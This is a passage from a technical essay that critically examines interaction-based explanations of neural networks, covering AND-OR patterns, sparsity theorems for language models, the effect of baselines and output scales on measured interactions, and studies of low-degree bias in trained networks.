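I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v_or(N without L), over all subsets L of S

An optimiser adjusts the γ values to minimise the sum of all absolute effects. It can also correct each output by up to 1% of the difference between the score on the full input and the score with all ten words masked. The last step discards the weak effects.

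The best split may not be unique, even for two words. In the earlier example, "bad" and "awful" scored −2 each alone and −3 together, so their dividends are −2, −2 and +1, with a total strength of 5. One alternative gives −1 to each word and −1 to their OR. Another gives −2 to the OR, −1 to the AND, and nothing to either word alone. Both reproduce all four outputs with the minimum total strength of 3, so the optimiser could return either, even though the first gives each word a separate effect and the second attributes the whole effect to interactions between them.

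With ten words, there are 1,024 outputs and about twice as many candidate patterns, so a short list of patterns is easier to find than with dividends alone. That makes AND-OR patterns a good way to compress the outputs, but the length of that list depends on the fitting procedure as well as on the network.

### Matching every masked input

A full list of dividends reproduces any function, even a table of random numbers, so universal matching is not evidence about trained networks when all the patterns are kept. Jie Ren and colleagues report a matching error of about 10⁻¹¹ for one network, compared with about 131 for Shapley values, but the algebra guarantees zero error apart from rounding.

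The empirical claim is that a short list matches almost as well. Jie Ren and colleagues report that 10 to 100 patterns were enough for most networks. However, their main measure of how much a list explains is generous:

R = (sum of absolute effects on the list) / (that sum + |net effect of everything left out|)

The numerator uses absolute values, but the omitted effects can cancel each other out. If the listed effects have a total strength of 10 and the omitted ones are +5 and −5, R is 100%. Reporting the short list's error across all masked inputs would be more informative.

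Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, plot outputs on all masked inputs against approximations from a shortened list of patterns. They found only a small error when they kept the strongest 3% or 5% of AND and OR patterns. But even 3% can be too many for a person to read easily. One of their example questions has 13 words, counting the answer options, and therefore 16,384 candidate patterns, of which 3% is about 490.

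### The three conditions of the theorem

Qihan Ren and colleagues give a proof that networks meeting three conditions have few salient dividends. The conditions concern how the output responds to masking, so the proof applies to any architecture.

The first condition is that interactions above some order M have no effect, where M is smaller than the number of features n. The stated reason is that masking any single word would remove a 100-word AND pattern, and a network that relied on such a pattern would probably be overfitting.

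The other two conditions use ū(m), the average rise in output over all ways of keeping m features, measured from the output when every feature is masked. The second condition is that ū(m) never falls as m grows. Individual words can still lower the score, as long as keeping more words doesn't lower it on average.

The third condition limits how fast the score collapses under masking:

ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)ᵖ ū(m), whenever m′ ≤ m

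Keeping half the features preserves at least half the average score if p is 1, and at least a quarter if p is 2. A classifier that still works on partly hidden objects should have a small p.

### The proof

The proof starts by grouping dividends by order. Let A(k) be the sum of all dividends of order k. A random selection of m features contains any particular set of size k with probability C(m, k)/C(n, k), so

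ū(m) = Σₖ [C(m, k)/C(n, k)] · A(k), for k from 1 to M and m of at least M

Next, the conditions limit the left-hand side. The second condition gives ū(m) ≥ 0, and setting m′ = 1 in the third gives ū(m) ≤ mᵖ ū(1), so the average score grows no faster than mᵖ.

Qihan Ren and colleagues use these limits to derive limits on the sums A(k). They write each A(k)/ū(1) as a series of powers of n and merge the largest powers into one term, λ(k)n^(p+δ), where λ(k) is between −1 and 1 and δ is the same for every order k. The equation above holds for m = n, n − 1 and so on down to n − M, and the coefficients in these equations prevent the merged terms from cancelling in all of them. In an equation where they do not cancel, the limits on ū(m) also limit δ. Each A(k) is then at most of order n^(p+δ) times ū(1).

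The last step goes from sums to counts. Positive and negative dividends of the same order can cancel, so let η(k) be A(k) divided by the sum of the absolute dividends of order k. If R(k) dividends of that order have a strength of at least τ, together they contribute at least τR(k) to the absolute sum. Therefore

R(k) ≤ |A(k)| / (τ|η(k)|)

When p is close to 1, δ is small, and there is little cancellation, this bound does not grow much faster than the number of features, while the number of possible sets of size k grows roughly as nᵏ.

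The proof gives a much weaker bound when cancellation is strong, because a tiny η(k) makes the bound very large. The proof also leaves δ dependent on the sums A(k). If the merged terms nearly cancel in the relevant equation, the limit on δ is loose, even if p is small.

### Salient interactions in three language models

Qihan Ren and colleagues tested the conditions on three language models, using the first 1,000 passages of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Each model had to predict a content word after a passage of at least 30 words. They chose ten words that could each be masked or kept, and left the others in place, which gives 1,024 possible patterns.

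| Model | Inputs meeting the second condition | Average salient interactions | Average bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-1.3B | 89.9% | 28.7 | 197.8 |
| LLaMA-7B | 84.5% | 50.5 | 293.2 |
| Aquila-7B | 87.5% | 30.1 | 184.2 |

The exponent p was around 0.9 to 1.5. Inputs that failed the second condition averaged 43 salient interactions for OPT, 80 for LLaMA and 66 for Aquila. These averages are small fractions of 1,024, but about 1.5 to 2.2 times those for inputs that met the condition. The difference supports the theory somewhat, since a more orderly response to masking went with fewer interactions.

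The number of salient interactions varied a lot between inputs. For OPT, the standard deviation was 52, nearly twice the mean of 29, so some inputs must have had far more than the mean. Qihan Ren and colleagues also discarded inputs on which the model predicted a word such as "the", or on which masking the ten words lowered the score by less than a set amount. The results therefore apply to confident predictions of content words.

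Because the experiment uses only ten chosen words, a count of 29 is also not a count for the whole passage. A passage of 30 words has about a billion subsets, and the experiment covers only those formed from the ten. An interaction between a chosen word and an unchosen one appears as part of the chosen word's own effect, because the unchosen word is always present.

### Why the counts cannot exceed the bound

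The gap between the counts and the bounds would appear for any function, so it does not test the theorem. By definition, |A(k)| divided by |η(k)| is the sum of the absolute dividends of order k, so the bound, evaluated exactly, is the total strength of the interactions divided by the threshold. No list can contain more than ten items that each make up at least a tenth of its total, and the same arithmetic applies to dividends from a trained network, an untrained one or a parity function.

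With the threshold at 5% of the strongest interaction, bounds of 184 to 293 correspond to a total strength of about 9 to 15 times the strongest interaction. This is a useful measurement, but it isn't a prediction from the three conditions. Testing those conditions would require predicting the count from p and n alone, before computing the dividends.

The first condition also ruled out very little in the experiment. Qihan Ren and colleagues set M to 9 with ten words as features, which excludes only the interaction among all ten. The other 1,022 nonempty sets of words could all have had effects.

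A low M would make the theorem more informative, but a network could still count as "sparse" even if every input interacted with every other. Suppose each of ten words adds 1 to the score and every pair adds another 0.15. This function satisfies all three conditions with M = 2 and p of about 1.44, which is within the range measured in the language models. All 55 of its single-word and pairwise effects exceed the 5% threshold, so it has nearly the same number of salient patterns as LLaMA, which averages about 51. Yet it contains no special phrases, only the same slight interaction between every two words. Supporting the claim about symbolic concepts therefore requires looking at which patterns are salient as well as how many there are.

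### Noise and the salience threshold

High-order dividends are sensitive to small changes in the output. A dividend of order s adds and subtracts 2ˢ outputs. If each output contains independent noise with variance σ², the dividend contains noise with variance 2ˢσ². At order ten, this noise has a standard deviation of 32σ.

Qihan Ren and colleagues handle this by adding a correction to each output before counting interactions. They fit the corrections to minimise the total strength of the interactions, and each can be up to 4% of the difference between the outputs on the full and fully masked inputs. An order-five dividend combines 32 outputs, so corrections of 4% could in principle shift it by up to 128% of that difference.

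A language model with fixed weights returns the same score, apart from rounding, each time it receives the same masked prompt. The "noise" is therefore mostly a small part of the model's behaviour that a short list of interactions does not explain. Removing it is reasonable if the aim is a summary accurate to within a few percent, but doing so weakens high-order interactions most. Qihan Ren and colleagues offer plots as evidence that these interactions are close to zero, but the plots come from outputs that had already had this noise removed and been split into AND and OR parts. The table above also used corrected outputs but counted only AND patterns.

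The claim does not depend heavily on the salience threshold. Qihan Ren and colleagues argue that most interactions below it are exactly zero, because a sum of so many positive and negative terms would rarely be tiny by chance. But they describe the strengths below the threshold as falling roughly exponentially, which leaves no clear gap between real interactions and zero. Even with an exponential decline, lowering the cut-off from 5% of the strongest interaction to 1% would increase the count by only about half, so the list would still be short.

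With a relative threshold, one very strong interaction can also hide many others. If one pattern has strength 25 and a hundred have strength 1, only the first passes a 5% threshold, although the others' combined strength is four times as large. Jie Ren and colleagues note that the choice of baseline values also affects sparsity, and they train the baselines to increase it.

### Exceptions and a network that plays Go

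Qihan Ren and colleagues list several kinds of function with many salient dividends, including parity, which they say breaks the second condition and is not typical of classification. They also trained a small network to judge whether ten-digit binary sequences contained an odd or even number of ones. It reached 100% accuracy on its training data, and p rose to between 9.9 and 19.7, so the third condition separates this task from the language-model examples.

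Periodic outputs, such as the sine of a sum of features, are another exception and also break the conditions. The reply for a large OR, such as the sky example, is to treat the whole OR as a single concept, remove it, and expect the rest to be sparse. This is a sensible way to describe the sky detector, but it changes the set of basic concepts to suit the function. One could equally treat a parity as a single concept, as the Walsh expansion does.

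Even an ordinary voting rule has the same problem. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when at least five of ten clues are present and 0 otherwise. Its output never falls as clues are added, so it meets the second condition, but it fails the other two. Although a person could describe this rule in one sentence, it has 638 nonzero dividends, and 176 of them exceed 5% of the largest.

A result from a real network also fits badly with the argument that high-order AND and OR patterns are rare in well-trained networks. In *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023) studied KataGo, a program that has beaten top human players. They selected ten stones on a board and measured how removing them changed the program's estimate of who would win. Most of the patterns they extracted were high-order.

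Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the way they removed stones. Real games have similar numbers of black and white stones, so KataGo's training included few unbalanced boards, and its scores on them are biased. They developed a correction. Their explanation is plausible, but it applies to most masking experiments, since a sentence with half its words blanked out is also unlike ordinary text. They still called the patterns sparse because 80% to 85% had negligible effects. That leaves roughly 300 to 400 of about 2,000 candidate patterns to describe 1,024 outputs.

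### Patterns shared across language models

If salient patterns reflect the task, different language models should share many of them. Lou and colleagues compared pairs of open models from several families, including Qwen, LLaMA, Gemma and the older BERT, using 20 prompts each from financial text and WikiText. They counted a pattern as shared if it was salient in both models and had the same sign.

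Most patterns were not shared. Each prediction had between 2 and 22 shared patterns and between 58 and 78 unshared ones. If two models each had 80 salient patterns drawn at random from about 2,000, they would share between one and two with the same sign, on average. The observed maximum of 22 is far above this level, but the minimum of 2 is not. A fair comparison would also draw random patterns of the same orders as the observed ones, because shared patterns tended to involve fewer words.

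Lou and colleagues emphasise a different figure. Among newer models, shared patterns accounted for 61% to 77% of the prediction score, while older or weaker models had lower figures. The measure compares the net effect of the shared patterns with the net effect of the others:

κ = |shared effects, added up| / (|shared effects, added up| + |unshared effects, added up|)

The unshared patterns largely cancelled, so their net effect was small. For example, if the shared effects add up to +1 and the unshared ones are +10 and −9.5, κ is 67%, although the unshared patterns have 19.5 times the strength of the shared ones. Lou and colleagues say that patterns that cancel behave like noise. But these patterns cancel only on the full input, and masking a few words can stop them from cancelling, so they may matter a great deal for predicting outputs on masked inputs. The theorem's bound is also weakest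 when cancellation is heavy.

Lou and colleagues also made agreement more likely by explaining, for each prompt, a word that both models ranked highly. Two models that agree on an answer probably have more in common on that prompt than on one where they disagree. The results are a reasonable first sign that newer models share some simple patterns, but 20 prompts per source is a small sample.

### Changes in prompt formatting

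A symbolic concept should survive a prompt change that does not affect meaning. Qin and colleagues tested this on 50 open language models with multiple-choice questions. They kept the question and options the same and changed template details such as letter case and separators. When "Answers" became "ANSWERS" in one example, the effect of "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

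The second kind of result was much more common. When the change altered the model's answer, about half of the salient patterns changed sign, as expected if the signs under the two templates were unrelated. Only 2.7% to 6.8% kept their sign and stayed within a factor of two of their original strength. Some disruption is unavoidable when the answer changes, but most salient patterns were unstable even when it stayed the same.

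Qin and colleagues also gave each model a sensitivity score by dividing the change in each salient effect by the average of its two absolute values. The score is 0 for an unchanged effect and 2 for one that reverses sign. The 50 models scored between 1.27 and 1.75. Even the lowest score would result if every effect kept its sign but grew or shrank more than fourfold. Larger models scored lower than smaller ones in the same family, and so did models with instruction tuning or worked examples in the prompt.

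Low-order patterns were the most stable and high-order patterns the least. This is consistent with the noise problem, so the unstable patterns may be partly artifacts of the measure. Either way, it is hard to call a pattern a concept if changing the capitalization around the question reverses its effect.

### The missing comparison with untrained networks

The measured sparsity arises because trained networks respond to masking in a far more orderly way than a random table of outputs would. In the three language models, about 3% to 5% of the dividends exceed 5% of the largest, whereas well over half would do so if the 1,024 outputs for ten features were independent random numbers.

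A more demanding comparison would use the same networks before training. The output of an untrained network may change smoothly as one masks features, unlike the values in a random table, and a nearly additive function of ten features has only about ten salient effects. The small number of salient dividends could therefore come partly from the architecture and the size of the initial weights. Li and Zhang's experiments with corrupted labels come closest to this control, but they measured transfer and agreement in direction rather than sparsity.

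Most of the evidence for symbolic concepts also comes from Zhang's group or people close to it. Wen Shen, the corresponding author for the work on prompt sensitivity, also appears to be a co-author of the theorem. Kang and colleagues, working separately, report that a few interactions dominate in language models too, but they count Walsh coefficients. As the AND and parity examples showed, a few Walsh coefficients can correspond to many dividends unless the interactions are also low-order.

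## How the baseline and the output scale change what is measured

Dividends and Walsh coefficients both summarise a network's outputs on masked inputs, and those outputs depend on the values that replace the masked features. Changing these values can change the number, order and strength of the interactions in the same network, so an interaction is a property of the network and the chosen values together.

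For f = x₁x₂x₃ at the input (1, 1, 1), a baseline of 0 gives a single third-order interaction, while a baseline of 0.5 gives seven equal effects: three main effects, three pairwise interactions and one third-order interaction. With a baseline of 0, masking any feature makes the output 0, so the only nonzero dividend is the third-order one, which is 1. With a baseline of 0.5, each masked feature halves the output, which is 0.5 with one feature masked, 0.25 with two and 0.125 with all three. Each feature then has a dividend of 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125, each pair has 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.125, and the triple has 1 − 1.5 + 0.75 − 0.125 = 0.125.

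If all three features have the same baseline b, a set of size s has a dividend of (1 − b)ˢ b³⁻ˢ.

| Baseline | Output with all masked | Each single feature | Each pair | Triple |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.081 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 | −4 | 8 |

With a baseline of 0.9, the function looks almost additive. Single features supply 90% of the change from baseline to input, and discarding effects below 5% of the strongest would remove the triple. With a baseline of −1, the triple is eight times as large as the output. Baselines close to the input favour low orders because each extra feature in a set multiplies the set's dividend by another small distance between input and baseline. A statement about the order of a network's interactions therefore needs to specify both the baseline and the basis.

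Changing the baseline can also change the sign of an interaction. Fumagalli and colleagues give the interaction in βx₁x₂ as β(x₁ − b₁)(x₂ − b₂), where b₁ and b₂ are the baseline values. For β = 1 and the input (3, 2), the interaction is 6 with a baseline of (0, 0) and −2 with a baseline of (4, 0).

A fixed baseline cannot create an interaction of higher order than those already in the function. For example, an additive function stays additive whatever constants replace its features. A nonzero third-order dividend is therefore good evidence that the network has an interaction of at least that order, but a zero dividend may only mean that the baseline hides such an interaction.

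### Ways of removing a feature

Zero and mean baselines need only one run of the network for each masked input, but neither is reliably neutral. A zero pixel is usually black, which is an ordinary colour in a photograph. The mean of an on/off feature may be 0.5, which no real input has. A blurred-image baseline removes fine detail but leaves large shapes visible.

Removing every word from a text doesn't guarantee a neutral score. Fumagalli and colleagues ran a sentiment model on "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The model scored the sentence 0.81 on a scale from −1 to 1, and still gave 0.54 with all the words removed. The effects of the words and their interactions therefore add up to only 0.27, the difference between the two scores.

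Using a reference distribution avoids relying on a single baseline value. Marginal sampling keeps the chosen features, copies the others from random training examples and averages the model's outputs, much as Expected Hessians averages over baselines. Conditional sampling uses only replacement values that plausibly occur alongside the kept features. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) compared these methods with using default values and with sampling each feature separately. To approximate conditional sampling, it trained a second model to predict the original model's output from the kept features alone.

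*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives an example where these methods produce different results. Two binary features, x₁ and x₂, are always equal, taking the values (0, 0) or (1, 1) with probability 1/2 each. The function is x₁x₂ and the input is (1, 1).

| Stand-in for masked features | Neither kept | One kept | Both kept | Contrast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
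| Zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Marginal draws of whole examples | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Each feature drawn separately | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Conditional draws | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |

The four methods give four different interaction strengths, one with the opposite sign from the rest. When removed features are drawn conditionally on the kept ones, keeping either feature reveals the other, so keeping both adds no information beyond keeping one.

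Drawing too few examples can also create false interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, tested this on a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar training examples. With 500 draws per masked input, the classifier appeared to have interactions among four and five features, but these partly disappeared with 5,000 draws. Using all 133,549 training examples changed little further.

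### Correlated features

Under conditional draws, correlation can make even an additive function appear to have interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg use f = x₁ + x₂, where both features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. If only x₁ is known, the expected value of x₂ is ρx₁, so the value function is (1 + ρ)x₁. By the same reasoning, it is (1 + ρ)x₂ if only x₂ is known. With both known, it is x₁ + x₂, and with neither, it is 0. The contrast is

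(x₁ + x₂) − (1 + ρ)x₁ − (1 + ρ)x₂ + 0 = −ρ(x₁ + x₂)

With ρ = 0.9 and the input (1, 1), each feature has a main effect of 1.9 and the pair has an interaction of −1.8. Across inputs, the interaction's variance is ρ², or 81%, of the output's variance. Drawing the missing features from their marginal distribution instead gives main effects of 1 and no interaction.

The negative term corrects for counting the shared information twice. In *INSTASHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) call this a redundant interaction, as opposed to a synergistic one, where features have a joint effect that neither has alone. They distinguish the two by the sign of the covariance between the interaction term and the output, which is negative for redundancy and positive for synergy. The usual interaction scores do not distinguish them, so a strong conditional interaction may reflect the data rather than the network.

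A feature that the network ignores can also appear to interact. In another example from Sundararajan and Najmi, the function is y² and the data also contain an unused feature x. Nearly all the data points (x, y) are (1, 1) or (1, 2), in equal numbers, so the mean output is about 2.5. The point (5, 5) is very rare. If x is 5, y must be 5 too, so knowing that either feature is 5 gives an output of 25. The contrast at (5, 5) is therefore 25 − 25 − 25 + 2.5 = −22.5.

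Sparse data can make matters worse, because with continuous measurements, each of an input's values may occur only once in the training set. Matching on a single feature then leaves one example, the input itself, so the value function equals the full output for every nonempty set. All the dividends (1,023 of them for ten features) have the same size and alternate in sign with order, whatever the network computes. Sundararajan and Najmi tried counting nearby values as matches, but the credit given to single features changed with how close the values had to be, and they found no clear way to choose that distance. The usual alternative is to fit a model of the conditional distribution. But this distribution is typically unknown, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out, so errors in the fitted model can also produce false interactions.

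Marginal draws break the correlations between kept and masked features, so the network receives combinations that were absent from its training data. Giles Hooker, in his 2007 work on functional ANOVA, calls this extrapolation. According to the documentation for *shapr* (2025), a software package for conditional Shapley values, the model's output on such implausible combinations has little practical relevance.

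Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, with mean 0 and variance 1. One network computes x₁ + x₂, and another computes x₁ + x₂ + 10(x₁ − x₂)². Their outputs are identical on all inputs from the data. At (1, 1), marginal draws give a contrast of 0 for the first network and −40 for the second, while conditional draws give −2 for both. The −40 reflects how the second network behaves when x₁ and x₂ differ, which matters only to someone who expects such inputs.

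Hooker proposed a decomposition that partly avoids both problems. It weights errors by the real distribution of inputs and requires each interaction term to be uncorrelated only with terms for subsets of its own features. An additive function meets this requirement without any interaction terms, so correlation between features doesn't create an interaction by itself. However, the terms no longer have a simple formula, and finding them requires solving a constrained least-squares problem for all of them together.

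Bordt and von Luxburg prove that marginal draws never produce interactions of a higher order than those in the function. For conditional draws, they prove this only when the features are independent. When features are dependent, conditional draws can produce an interaction even for x₁ + x₂, which has none. Marginal draws are therefore safer for measuring the order of interactions in a network, provided that its behaviour on unusual combinations of feature values is relevant.

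### Learning the baseline

Quanshi Zhang's group instead chooses the baseline that makes a network's interactions sparsest. In *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argue that masking a feature should remove every pattern that contains it without creating new ones. A bad baseline leaves part of a pattern behind, which shows up as extra patterns among the remaining features.

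Ren and colleagues give the example f = w(x₁ − 2)(x₂ − 3) at the input (3, 4). With a baseline of (2, 3), masking either feature makes the output zero, so the only nonzero dividend is w, for the pair. With a baseline of (1, 1), the dividends are 2w for the empty set, −4w and −3w for the single features, and 6w for the pair. They prove that, for a single product like this, m wrong baseline values can turn one pattern into up to 2ᵐ. For three wrong values the maximum is eight, which x₁x₂x₃ reaches with a baseline of 0.5 (seven effects plus the nonzero baseline output).

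From this, Ren and colleagues argue by Occam's razor that the simplest set of patterns probably reflects how the network works. Ideally, they would choose the baseline values that minimise the total number of dividends above a threshold across many inputs. Counting these dividends takes too long for large inputs, so they instead adjust the baseline values by gradient descent to reduce a loss that penalises the effect of adding a feature when few others are present. They use this loss because wrong baselines typically break a high-order pattern into many low-order ones.

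On 100 synthetic functions, the method found the correct baseline value for at least 98% of the features, whether the search began at 0, 0.5 or 1. On a set of functions from earlier work by Tsang and colleagues, it found 87% to 92% of the baseline values that had a known answer. These tests show that the optimiser works. But the correct baseline in these tests is the one that gives the simplest description of the formula, so they cannot show that such a baseline is the right one for a trained network.

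Ren and colleagues measured the strength of interactions in 20 handwritten digits from MNIST and 20 small photographs from CIFAR-10, before and after masking random parts of each image. They subtracted the strength found in white noise and divided by the strength in the original image, so lower values mean that masking removed more of the interaction strength.

| Masking method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
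| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blur | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Conditional draws | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned baseline | 0.22 | 0.12 |

The learned baseline unsurprisingly did best, since it was trained to reduce much the same quantity that the comparison measures. Among the standard methods, using mean values as the baseline worked best on MNIST and worst on CIFAR-10, so a baseline that suits one network and dataset may not suit another.

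Reporting sparsity as a finding carries a serious risk of circularity if the baseline was chosen to increase it. Ren and colleagues justify their criterion partly with their group's earlier evidence that networks have sparse interactions, but that work also trained its baselines to increase sparsity. A network's interaction count at its best baseline shows how sparse a description can be, which may differ from how sparse it is with an ordinary baseline.

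However, the method has little freedom to make interactions sparse. With ten features, it adjusts only ten baseline values, while there are 1,023 dividends for nonempty sets. Ten numbers could not make a random table of outputs sparse, so a very short list of interactions is still evidence about the network. That evidence is weaker if each input gets its own baseline, which the method allows, because the baseline could then move towards the input until masking changes nothing and every interaction disappears. A fairer test would learn one baseline on some inputs, count interactions on others, and repeat the whole procedure on an untrained network.

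Learning the baseline may also distort the distribution of interaction orders. The training loss penalises low-order effects, so the remaining interactions should look higher in order than they would with a neutral baseline. Counts of low-order and high-order patterns at a learned baseline therefore aren't comparable with counts at a fixed one.

### Logits, probabilities and decisions

Changing the output scale can create or remove interactions without changing the inputs. With a baseline of 0 and the input (1, 1), the function exp(x₁ + x₂) has a contrast of e² − e − e + 1, or about 2.95. Its logarithm, x₁ + x₂, has a contrast of 0. With ten features, the exponential of the sum has 1,023 nonzero dividends, and its logarithm has ten.

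The same issue arises in classifiers because they turn logits into probabilities with an S-shaped curve. If two features each add 2 to the logit and do not interact on that scale, they can still interact on the probability scale.

| Logit with both masked | Probability: neither, one, both | Contrast in logits | Contrast in probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −4 | 0.02, 0.12, 0.50 | 0 | +0.28 |
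| −2 | 0.12, 0.50, 0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.50, 0.88, 0.98 | 0 | −0.28 |

The same two features can reinforce each other, act independently or overlap, depending only on where they start on the curve that converts the model's score to a probability. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) therefore defines "no interaction" separately for differences in probability, log-probabilities and log-odds. The shape of the curve also matters. *BELIEF in Dependence* (2022) notes that logistic and probit models, which use slightly different curves, treat interactions differently.

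Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, worked out how the output scale affects Shapley values for a model with two independent features. Each feature's Shapley value depends only on that feature in log-odds, but in probabilities it also depends on the other feature's value and on both variances. Changing the scale can also change which feature matters most, or whether a feature appears to raise or lower the output. For instance, if both features are at their means and the predicted probability of "yes" is above one half, each feature's Shapley value is zero in log-odds but positive in probability.

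When the baseline is a reference distribution, the order of averaging and rescaling also matters. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives an example in which a prediction's log-odds are 0 or 4 with equal probability. The log-odds average 2, but the corresponding probabilities, 0.50 and 0.98, average 0.74, which converts back to log-odds of 1.05. Averaging log-odds and averaging probabilities therefore produce different games, and possibly different interactions, even if the final scores are on the same scale.

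Final decisions are the most extreme case. The earlier five-of-ten voting rule has 638 nonzero dividends, all of them interactions. The count of clues behind it is additive, so it has only ten nonzero dividends, one for each clue, and no interactions.

Some interactions remain under any rescaling that preserves the order of outputs. In the "not bad" example, "bad" lowered the score on its own but raised it after "not". An increasing function keeps those effects opposite, so the interaction is present in logits, probabilities and every other such scale. When one feature changes only the size of another's effect, a nonlinear rescaling that preserves order may remove the interaction.

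### How much rankings change in practice

In *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, Oh (2026) replaced marginal sampling with conditional sampling in a test on the function x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃x₄, where x₁ and x₃ had a correlation of about 0.8. The task was to rank the interacting pair, x₃ and x₄, first for each input. Conditional sampling ranked it first every time when applied to the true function, but only 79% of the time for random forests and 84% for boosted trees and for neural networks. Oh reports that marginal sampling did better for the two tree models.

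This was a mild version of the change, because Oh's conditional sampler uses one training example similar to the input for all four conditions of the contrast. An additive function then has a contrast of exactly zero, so the test could not produce the false interaction −ρ(x₁ + x₂). Full conditional draws, which depend on the features kept in each condition, could disrupt the rankings more.

Fumagalli and colleagues tested those draws with four features and the function 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, which doesn't use x₄. With a correlation of 0.9 between every pair of features, each feature, including x₄, had a similarly large effect when kept alone but a small effect when added to the other three. This large gap implies strong interactions, mostly redundancy between features. With a fixed baseline, the explanations did not change with the correlation.

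Rescaling the interaction score, rather than the network's output, can also change how pairs rank. The H-statistic's denominator lowers the score of pairs with strong main effects. When Gao and Sun (2026) removed the denominator in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, without changing the fitted models, the share of true interactions found among the 15 highest-ranked pairs rose from 48% to 88%. Their models were boosted trees, but Oh found the H-statistic even less reliable on neural networks. It identified only 15% of the true pairs there, while averaged Shapley interaction scores identified 100%.

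None of these experiments ranked the same interactions in both logits and probabilities. The arithmetic shows that the two rankings can differ, but not how often they do in trained networks.

### Matching the comparison to the question

Mathematics alone does not determine one correct comparison. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that every way of splitting a function into main effects and interactions corresponds to some value function, and vice versa. Some comparisons still fit a given question better than others, so the choice is not arbitrary.

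Marginal draws or a fixed baseline are appropriate for studying the formula that the network computes, such as whether it combines two inputs at all. Conditional draws suit questions about what a feature reveals in the world, including what one can infer from it about other features. Oh describes this as a choice between being true to the model and true to the data. A claim about the order and strength of interactions inside a network is about the model, so conditional draws can mislead by adding interactions that come from the data.

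The right scale also depends on how the results will be used. Gao and Sun measure insurance models on a logarithmic scale, where factors that each multiply the claim rate do not interact. A bank that wants to predict its number of defaults needs probabilities. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024) makes a similar point about individuals, most of whom care about the probability. Multiplying a person's odds by five raises a probability of 20% to 56%, but one of 90% only to 98%. Logits are better for studying how a network adds up evidence, though they magnify differences between near-certain predictions. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% adds 2.3 to the logit, more than going from 50% to 90%.

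Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They suggest a baseline that keeps the applicant's own values for anything fixed, such as age, so that the explanation credits only features the applicant can alter. This suits the applicant, but masking age then changes nothing, so every dividend that involves age is zero. An auditor who used this baseline to check whether the model treats income differently at different ages would find no interaction, even if the model had a strong one.

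## Whether trained networks favour low-order interactions

A network whose inputs are on/off from the start needs no stand-in values. Every combination of inputs is real, so the Walsh expansion describes the network's whole behaviour rather than its response to masking. Most research on whether networks favour low-order interactions therefore uses small networks with on/off inputs. A network has a low-degree bias (degree here means order) if it tends to learn low-order terms over high-order terms that fit the training data equally well.

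### Networks before training

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, looked for a bias in untrained networks. Their network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. It can compute almost all of the 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions of those inputs. They set the weights at random up to ten billion times and recorded the function each time. Some functions came up far more often than others, and all the common ones had a list of 128 outputs that compresses well.

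A compressible function can still have high order. The parity of all seven inputs, for example, has a very regular list of outputs, but its only Walsh term has order seven. Valle Pérez and colleagues also found that common functions tend to be less sensitive to changes in their inputs, which is closer to a preference for low orders.

The result depends on the type of network. In *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, Yang and Salman (2019) repeated the experiment with 10,000 random networks of each type. More than 10% of the ReLU networks computed the same function. When they replaced ReLU with erf, an S-shaped activation, and gave the weights a variance of 4, no two networks computed the same function.

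To explain the difference, they calculated the average squared Walsh coefficients of very wide random networks. In the ReLU network, the constant term accounts for more than 80% of the total. Most of the network's apparent preference for simple functions is therefore a preference for outputs that barely change with the input, and this is weak evidence about interactions. In an erf network with 32 layers, all odd-order coefficients have the same average square and all even-order ones are zero. Seven inputs form 7 sets of size one, 35 of size three, 21 of size five and one of size seven. About 55% of the variance is therefore at order three, 33% at order five and 11% in main effects.

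Yang and Salman prove that, in fully connected networks, a Walsh coefficient's average square is never larger than that of a coefficient two orders lower. But this is a weak bias, since the two averages are equal in the 32-layer erf network. There are also many more medium-sized sets of inputs than small ones, so high orders can dominate the variance even if each of their coefficients is small.

In ReLU networks trained on functions of 128 inputs, the best depth increased with the order of the target, and adding layers beyond that depth made the results worse. *Neural Redshift* (2024), using other measures of complexity, similarly concludes that each architecture has a preferred level of complexity, which common components such as ReLU set low. The preferred level also varied with weight size and the number of layers.

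### When two functions fit the same data

In *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022) held one input fixed during training, which made a low-order term indistinguishable from a high-order one. They then let that input vary during testing.

Their worked example has four inputs, each equal to 1 or −1, so that a product of inputs is a parity function:

f = ½x₂x₃ + ½x₃x₄ + ½x₁x₂x₃ − ½x₁x₃x₄

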